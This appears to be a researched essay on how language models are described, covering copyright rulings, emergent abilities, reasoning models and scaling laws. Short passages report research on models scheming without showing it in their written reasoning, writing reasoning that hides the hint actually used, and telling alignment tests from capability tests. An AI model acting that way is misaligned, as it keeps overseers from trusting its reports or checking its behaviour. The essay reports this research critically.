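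Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training and copyright in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the trained models kept compressed copies of their books. He still held that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for building a library from pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the fair use ruling.

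In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Llama would produce no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even under prompts designed to extract it. That fits the 0.13 percent that Cooper and colleagues measured for *Sandman Slim*, the lead plaintiff's novel, but the finding would have been very different for *Harry Potter*. Chhabria ruled for Meta but said that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

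The London High Court gave the industry a sentence to quote in its defence. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, ruled that it was not. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes her as writing that the weights store no infringing copy and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

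Getty argued that something can be an infringing copy in law without containing a copy, so the court did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation like the extraction studies. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point and refused Stability permission to appeal a finding of trade mark infringement, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. A win for Getty might change little, because the web version of the model would presumably escape liability. Stability hosts that version on servers outside Britain, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

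A week after the London ruling, a Munich court ruled the other way in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced. The court held that both "the memorisation in the language models" and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, according to Briefly's *German court rules against OpenAI in music copyright case*. The legal blog TechnoLlama reports that the court also granted an injunction and ordered OpenAI to disclose information, with damages to follow.

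The court also found that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, clearly did not apply. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to centre on whether a model that has memorised a text counts as a copy of it.

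The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the American music generator Suno over six songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, which is published by a branch of a journalists' union, the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards detail but still holds the work. The court also examined Suno's training in the United States under American law and rejected the fair use defence, finding that Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

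Farrell and colleagues had also called models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data. They used the comparison to explain why models are not minds, but in Munich it helped to establish liability. A description that makes a model sound unintelligent can therefore cost a company money if it also makes the model sound like a copying machine. Companies do better with the word "learn". Alsup's fair use ruling compared Claude's training to that of a reader who hopes to become a writer, a comparison much closer to the inflationary view than to "just autocomplete".

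### Who gains from each description

Authors and publishers gain when courts treat models as compressed copies, since copies need licences. GEMA wants fees for training as well as for outputs. Getty sells the licences it says Stability should have bought. The extraction studies support part of the rights holders' case, but Cooper and colleagues found that both sides in these lawsuits exaggerate.

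Academics also have interests, though less obvious ones. Bender has a book to sell, and told Jaffe that computational linguistics should not be "subservient" to AI research, a legitimate view that also defends Bender's own field. Farrell and colleagues conclude that mapping the effects of models is among the central tasks of the social sciences, in which most of them work. Researchers who look inside models have the opposite incentive, because their work matters more if there is something interesting to find. Journalists on either side of the argument have readers to keep. *The Atlantic* signed a licensing deal with OpenAI and still published Harper's critical essay a year later.

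The phrase "just autocomplete" would almost certainly have spread without industry money, unlike the tobacco companies' doubts that smoking causes cancer. It is short and funny, and it describes something users could see for themselves in early chatbots.

### What the phrase does to judgements of risk

"Just autocomplete" usefully encourages people to check what a chatbot tells them. The usual reason for checking, that a model has no conception of truth, as Farrell and colleagues say, is too simple. Anthropic found that one internal pattern makes Claude decline to answer by default, and that a second pattern, active for familiar names, switches the first off. When researchers activated the second pattern for an invented person, Michael Batkin, Claude answered that he played chess. Claude therefore has some internal signal of what information it has, and some false answers occur when the signal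 misfires. A user who believes that models only guess will be rightly cautious but will not know why one answer is more reliable than another.

The phrase is a much worse guide to what models can do. A reader told that a program merely predicts words may conclude that it cannot write working software, deceive anyone or solve a hard problem in mathematics, but none of that follows. The newsletter Today in Tabs goes further and says that humanity understands language models "perfectly well", because a programmer has written a complete one in 200 lines of code. Those lines specify how the model learns, but researchers are still working out what large models have learned.

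Testing can suffer for the same reason. Hanna and Ameisen warn that unspoken planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor its written reasoning, and Ma and Rui warn that tests of behaviour alone may underestimate how much a model plans. An evaluator who takes "it only predicts the next word" literally has no reason to look for hidden planning. Anthropic's researchers at first expected roughly the same of how models write rhymes, and changed their minds because they ran an experiment that could prove them wrong.

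## “Emergent abilities” and “reasoning” as descriptions of what models do

"Just autocomplete" makes language models sound simpler than they are, while "emergent abilities" and "reasoning" can make them sound more mysterious or more human. Researchers gave both terms fairly narrow meanings, but audiences understood them much more broadly when companies used them in interviews and product launches.

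### What researchers meant by "emergent"

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large systems can behave in ways nobody would predict from their parts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to AI. Twelve of its sixteen authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, and three at Stanford.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of test scores against model size, the line for such an ability stays near random guessing and then climbs steeply. According to the paper, nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the line from the smaller models.

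GPT-3's arithmetic is a standard example of an emergent ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that the version with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while those with 13 billion and 175 billion got 8 percent and 80 percent. Some techniques also worked only at scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat an ordinary prompt only in models with roughly 100 billion weights.

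Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model with a similar design and 540 billion weights, later beat chance, so greater size had overcome what looked like a permanent limit.

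Wei and colleagues were more careful than many people who later borrowed the term. They noted that an ability can appear in a smaller model if the training data is better, and warned that a strict scoring rule may make gradual improvement look like a jump. When they checked six of their tasks, larger models gave the correct answers higher probability even at sizes where the test scores stayed flat. They thought strict scoring was at best a partial explanation, because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

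### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The next year, Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expanded that warning into an alternative explanation. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. This is the model's expected score on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer. If the test counts correct tokens instead, the expected score is 10p.

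| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily and the last one rises sharply, although both describe the same models. Short tests make the effect look even sharper. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of answering each question perfectly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to have no ability.

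Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the formula made predictions they could test. They collected GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. The jump appeared when they required a perfect answer and disappeared when they counted how many digits were wrong. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

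"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full or no credit for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by picking a suitable scoring rule.

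This is strong evidence that many of the published jumps came partly from how performance was measured. However, the arithmetic results cover only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so they cannot rule out a more abrupt change in that range.

The purpose of the scoring rule also matters. Someone who asks for a sum wants the whole number to be right, and someone worried about cyberattacks wants to know whether a model can complete every step of a break-in. If an attack has ten steps, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 80 to 99 percent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. An observer tracking that rate might have forecast the gradual improvement, but the danger would still arrive quickly.

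The paper supports a claim about how performance on particular tests changes with model size, but some accounts of it went further. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches AI courses, relied on the same paper. People who want fewer rules on AI benefit when the public hears that emergence is a mirage, just as people who want more rules benefit from the fear that models will suddenly acquire dangerous skills.

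### Abilities that start at a threshold

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) responded to the mirage argument by plotting test scores against training loss instead of model size. Training loss is a model's average error when it predicts text. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests regardless of their size.

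On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved smoothly from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. A loss of 2.2 means a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 percent.

The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the examination questions using the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability can rise by tiny amounts, but it stayed flat until the same point. A second gradual measure, the Brier score, improved somewhat before the threshold. Du and colleagues discount this because the score can improve without the model getting better at the task, though a supporter of the mirage argument could reasonably see it as the early progress they would expect.

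Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold, so the study supports the claim that abilities are hard to predict more than the claim that they appear all at once. Du and colleagues also redefined emergence in terms of loss instead of size, since if loss is what matters, a smaller model with better training can have an ability that a larger one lacks. Two of the four authors worked at Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that sells language models, and any such company benefits from the paper's suggestion that further scaling may bring new abilities. But the researchers varied size and data separately and tested the main objection directly, which matters more than their affiliation.

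The dispute is still open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes abrupt, hard-to-predict improvements on particular tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wei's definition of emergent abilities but also gives Schaeffer's objection to the claim that they appear suddenly.

### A stricter use of the word

Krakauer and colleagues, who all have positions at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, object instead that AI researchers misuse the word "emergence" to mean either a sudden jump in a test score or any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have.

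In their field, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised so that a much simpler description can predict its behaviour. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and speed without following a single molecule. The change doesn't have to be sudden. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would therefore have to look inside it, because a graph of test scores cannot show whether the model has formed compact internal concepts that replace many separate details.

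Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable, but it cannot reason by analogy from arithmetic to something new. They define intelligence as doing more with less, by applying a few ideas to many problems, and argue that language models at best show emergent capability. Their argument is partly historical, since developers have trained very large models to do well on many tests. But how a model was trained is weak evidence of what it has learned, so answering the question requires the evidence from inside the models that they themselves ask for.

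### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

Most people met the word "emergent" in a simpler form. On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they aren't expected to have", according to BuzzFeed News. The programme then showed a Google model answering questions in Bengali, and Pelley said it had adapted on its own to a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali".

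Google had trained the model, PaLM, on Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM gave Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026 percent. The dataset contained 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Mitchell added that no AI can produce a well-formed language that it has never had access to.

Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. A spokesman said that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions, and that the model "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". This is a much smaller claim than the one viewers heard. A model trained on a lot of Bengali and English text could then translate between the two, which is impressive but not very mysterious.

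Even the smaller claim needs a correction. When Pichai presented PaLM at Google's developer conference in 2022, he said that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster of Google published *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, a study of PaLM's training data. It found over 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages, including about 43,000 in Bengali and English. The pairs were there unintentionally, for example because a web page had a translation underneath the original text.

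Briakou and colleagues also tested how much these accidental translations mattered by training small models without them. For widely used languages, a model with 1 billion weights became much worse at translating into English, losing 7.4 points on a standard 100-point scale. A model with 8 billion weights lost only 2 to 3 points. Larger models therefore seem to depend less on such translations, which supports Google's view that PaLM generalised. Nobody ran the experiment on the full-sized model or on Bengali alone.

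### What Google gained from a mystery

Google had just released its chatbot, Bard, to catch up with Microsoft, whose Bing search engine used OpenAI's models. Claiming that a machine teaches itself languages makes a company sound ahead of its competitors. Less than four weeks after the broadcast, Google launched PaLM's successor. In the announcement, *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023), Ghahramani wrote of the "surprising and delightful capabilities" that had emerged as the company's models grew.

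Describing a model as mysterious can also move responsibility away from the company. Pichai told Pelley that people in the field call part of the technology a "black box", and Pelley asked why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai answered that we don't fully understand the human mind either. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* quotes a later blog post in which Emily Bender called this answer a rhetorical sleight of hand, because companies do not release human beings on society. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties makes it harder to create appropriate regulation.

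That seems right about the Bengali story, but much less so about the black box. Researchers cannot explain most of what large models do, and a company that says so on national television gives regulators a reason to step in. Pichai also declined to choose between the view that models only repeat what they have read and the view that they show emergent creativity and reasoning, and said people should approach the question with humility.

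Mitchell said that the story served Google's public relations goals and called it "disinformation", which implies intent. The false statement that PaLM had no training in Bengali came from CBS, which did not respond on the record. Google's executives made the vaguer remarks around it, in a programme that CBS edited. Google had already published the correct figure, 0.026 percent, in a paper, so it could easily have prevented the error, but no internal documents show whether anyone there noticed it before the broadcast. Mitchell had interests too, though they do not affect the accuracy of that figure. Google had dismissed Mitchell from its AI ethics team after the dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, promotes open alternatives to models like Google's.

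### OpenAI's o1 and the language of thinking

The word "reasoning" has a similar history. Jason Wei, the first author of the emergence paper, also led the 2022 Google paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting. Its title says that such prompting "elicits reasoning". Google wrote in a post on its website, *Understanding the world through language*, that PaLM could use a chain of thought "to explain its thought process", and that this improved people's understanding of how a model arrives at its answers.

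OpenAI turned the idea into a product in September 2024, when it announced o1, the first in a series of reasoning models. It said these models spend more time thinking before they respond, much as a person would. The company showed users only a summary of the intermediate steps, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw steps. Customers who built software on o1 paid for the hidden tokens as well as the visible ones. By early 2025 Google and Anthropic were also selling models with "thinking" in their names or settings.

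Part of this language is easy to test. If the intermediate steps help, a reasoning model should solve problems that an ordinary model cannot, even when both produce the same amount of text. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, made this comparison. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when allowed enough attempts to use the same number of tokens. The reasoning models did better on a harder competition from 2024, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition.

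This suggests that o1 and its successors had a real advantage on hard problems, and that on easier ones a lot of the benefit came from using more compute. Shojaee and colleagues hesitated to conclude even that. Models did worse on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, although people had found it easier, which may mean that the models' training data included answers to the older problems.

### Apple's puzzles

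To avoid that problem, they used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The models, which included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to list the moves without using tools. A program checked every move.

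On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while writing less. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed almost every time. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of steps, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving a model the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

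*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the result, and that critics of AI presented it as proof that the models were only parrots.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most serious objection was that Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which has no solution. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes more than 320,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they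 almost always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

Apple's revised paper accepts part of this and leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, which take only one or two thousand tokens, and on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Output limits cannot explain those failures, and Lawsen concedes that the models stopped well short of the limit. He thinks they chose to abbreviate. The programs don't settle the matter either, because the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and reproducing it is a different skill from carrying it out.

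The scoring rule deserves at least as much attention as the token limit. Apple counted an answer as correct only if every move was valid, so the arithmetic behind the mirage argument applies in reverse if a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability, however many disks there are.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect answer at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
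| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, its performance "collapses" between five and ten disks although its skill never changes. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks would probably slip somewhere too, and Apple did not test people on the puzzles. Occasional slips would also explain why giving models the solution method didn't help, since knowing the method does not prevent slips.

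They cannot explain everything. With a fixed error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point whatever the size of the puzzle, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. On River Crossing it could go wrong by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

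Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, independent researchers in Spain, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. On River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable versions, and the model reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, a puzzle that very few sequences of moves can solve. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's original River Crossing results had greatly exaggerated the failure.

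Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures exactly and sometimes failed on short ones. These findings are useful, but they fall far short of supporting the title's suggestion that the models' thinking was an illusion.

### Apple's stake

Apple had reasons to like this conclusion. It had no leading model of its own, had postponed an improved version of Siri three months earlier, and relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT for some requests that its own software could not handle. The paper came out just before Apple's annual developer conference. If customers believed that rivals' reasoning models were overrated, Apple's delay would look less serious.

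Nobody has produced evidence that Apple's management asked for the paper or influenced it. Four of the six researchers had already published a sceptical paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, so they already held their view, as Mark Hegsted's group at Harvard did. But unlike Hegsted's group, which did not work for the sugar industry, they worked for the interested company when they wrote both papers. The Apple researchers published their prompts and described their simulators in detail, which let outsiders find the unsolvable puzzles within days. Companies that sell reasoning models have the opposite stake, and many of the people who rushed to defend the models used or built them.

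### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

A chatbot's chain of reasoning is not always a record of how the model reached its conclusion, as in the cases described in the first section, though readers naturally take it as one. Researchers call written steps "faithful" if they are such a record, and have tested this in several ways.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer is to tamper with the steps. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut Claude's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. If the answer stays the same after half the argument is removed, the argument probably did not produce it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models often still gave the right answer after such tampering. If the tampering was an inserted mistake, an unchanged answer is weaker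 evidence, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected for it.

Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported similar tests on reasoning models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The result is more credible because Anthropic was reporting a flaw in a product it sells as capable of extended thinking.

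Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. Models sometimes gave the same answer to opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and wrote a different justification each time. Reasoning models also did this, but less often than ordinary ones.

Training a model to reason therefore seems to make its steps more faithful without making them reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an earlier comparison that used only one kind of hint and reached the same conclusion. The paper also reports that the hidden steps may be more faithful than the answer users see, which is a reason to let outside evaluators read them. The evaluation organisation METR, in a 2025 post listed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), argues that written steps can be highly informative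 even when not strictly faithful. A monitor looking for cheating may only need the steps to mention it often enough.

Google was therefore partly right to claim in its post that a chain of thought helps people understand how a model arrives at its answers. But a bank that refused a loan based on a model's answer would be mistaken to treat the steps as a full explanation of the refusal.

### The record in late 2026

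Since 2025, AI has produced mathematical results that bear on whether models can "really" reason. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The month before, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. Only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the models mostly did not succeed by searching for exceptions.

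The models could not have memorised proofs of these statements, because none existed. Models can reason, if reasoning means finding a long chain of valid steps to a conclusion that nobody had reached. A proof does not show whether they do so consciously or in the way a human mind does. Apple's suggestion of fundamental barriers has held up poorly, although its experiments tested the models of early 2025 and did not let them use tools.

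The proofs are little evidence of whether a model's written steps are faithful, because a proof is valid however the model came to write it. A checker can confirm it without knowing the model's internal processes. This is part of why progress in mathematics has been so fast, since a system can fail a thousand times, easily discard the failures and keep the one attempt that passes.

Consistency matters more when work doesn't come with a checker, and most work doesn't. Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but the same five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question.

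The same arithmetic explains some of that fall. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and errs at random will get five tries in a row right about 86 percent of the time. Requiring consistency will lower any imperfect score, but the size of the drop shows that many failures are intermittent, so a user who tests a model once may never see them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

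In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, where "complete" means succeeding half the time. A model with that success rate is very useful when its results are easy to check, as with a proof or a program with good tests. But someone who wants it to process insurance claims overnight with nobody checking needs to know how often it fails, which can't be learned from the word "reasoning".

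## “Scaling solves it”: a fitted curve and an investment case

When a chatbot makes a mistake, its defenders often say that the next, larger model won't. "Scaling solves it" has a better scientific basis than most popular explanations of AI, because it starts from a formula that researchers fitted to data and others have checked and corrected. More money also depends on it than on any of the other explanations.

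### How loss falls as compute grows

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happened when OpenAI trained models of very different sizes on varying amounts of web text. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, text or compute. If a developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text, the curve is

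L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. This one held while compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million.

With an exponent as small as 0.05, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29 percent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰). The table starts from a loss of 2 and converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token.

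| Compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.78 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.59 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 37% |

Developers value the curve because it is predictable. A company can train a series of small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it. But each tenfold increase in compute costs much more than the one before and reduces the loss by less.

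Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss", because no model can always predict the next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a minimum loss to the formula, which it treats as a "local empirical model". The exponent can differ from one range to another and may not hold beyond the range researchers have tested.

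### The 2022 correction

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase one only by reducing the other. Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mostly to make models larger. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

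Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on a large set of exam questions, and cost less to run because it was smaller.

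The earlier advice was wrong partly because of the training schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model's weights smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through a run, when the loss was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Most of their models were also much smaller than those developers later built.

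Other researchers have since confirmed the rule of roughly equal growth. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites one group that found the best balance shifts toward less text when the text is higher quality.

Commercial interest does not seem to explain the error, because the error hurt both DeepMind and OpenAI. It does show that calling a fitted formula a "law" can hide the formula's flaws. The error influenced some of the most expensive projects in the field for two years, and correcting it produced a much better model with no additional compute.

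### From lower loss to a model people can rely on

The scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is not what customers pay for. Anyone who concludes from them that "scaling solves it" is also assuming that lower loss brings useful abilities, and that those abilities come with reliability and safety.

Decent evidence links lower loss to greater ability. Chinchilla had lower loss and better test scores. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls it "fascinating" how well loss still tracks the way models seem to perform in practice. But the formula does not predict which abilities will arrive, or when. The study of training loss in the previous section found that some test scores do not move until loss falls below a threshold. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects lower loss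 to bring further transformative abilities, but says he does not know which, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The gap between loss and ability also affects laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight.

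The inference from ability to reliability is weaker. In March 2026 METR reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's tests (METR's *Notes*). KIberblick reports that on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that appeared in November 2026, the best coding agents passed almost two thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of the 101 tasks. Larger models have generally been more reliable than smaller ones, so scaling helps, but how fast it helps has to be measured separately because an 11 percent fall in loss does not mean 11 percent fewer mistakes in people's work.

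Safety depends even less directly on loss. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that, among other things, teaches a model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". More capable models can also be harder to check. A METR team found in November 2026 that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake.

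### How the curve became a case for spending

In his February 2025 blog post "Three Observations", Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is a fair summary of the curve, though it replaces "loss" with "intelligence". A logarithmic relationship means that each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same improvement, which on its own is a reason for investors to be careful.

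Altman's case for spending came from a different observation, that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". No scaling law covers the claim about value, and Altman offered no data for it. It may still be true, since a model that can only just do an accountant's job is probably worth far more than one that falls just short. But it is an economic forecast that Altman made while raising money, and it sounds more solid than it is because it appears beside a well-tested formula.

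He also observed that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This is excellent for customers but less reassuring for investors, because an expensive model soon has to compete with cheap ones that are just as good.

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In January 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a broader account with three scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training and "test-time" scaling, in which a model uses more compute while it answers. Nvidia also wrote on its blog that a hard question could take over 100 times the compute of a single ordinary answer.

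Huang had a point, because reasoning models do improve when they have more compute for working through a problem. But researchers have studied the two newer laws much less than the original, and the three together are hard to disprove, because if gains from pretraining slow down, the other two can still be cited as reasons to buy more chips.

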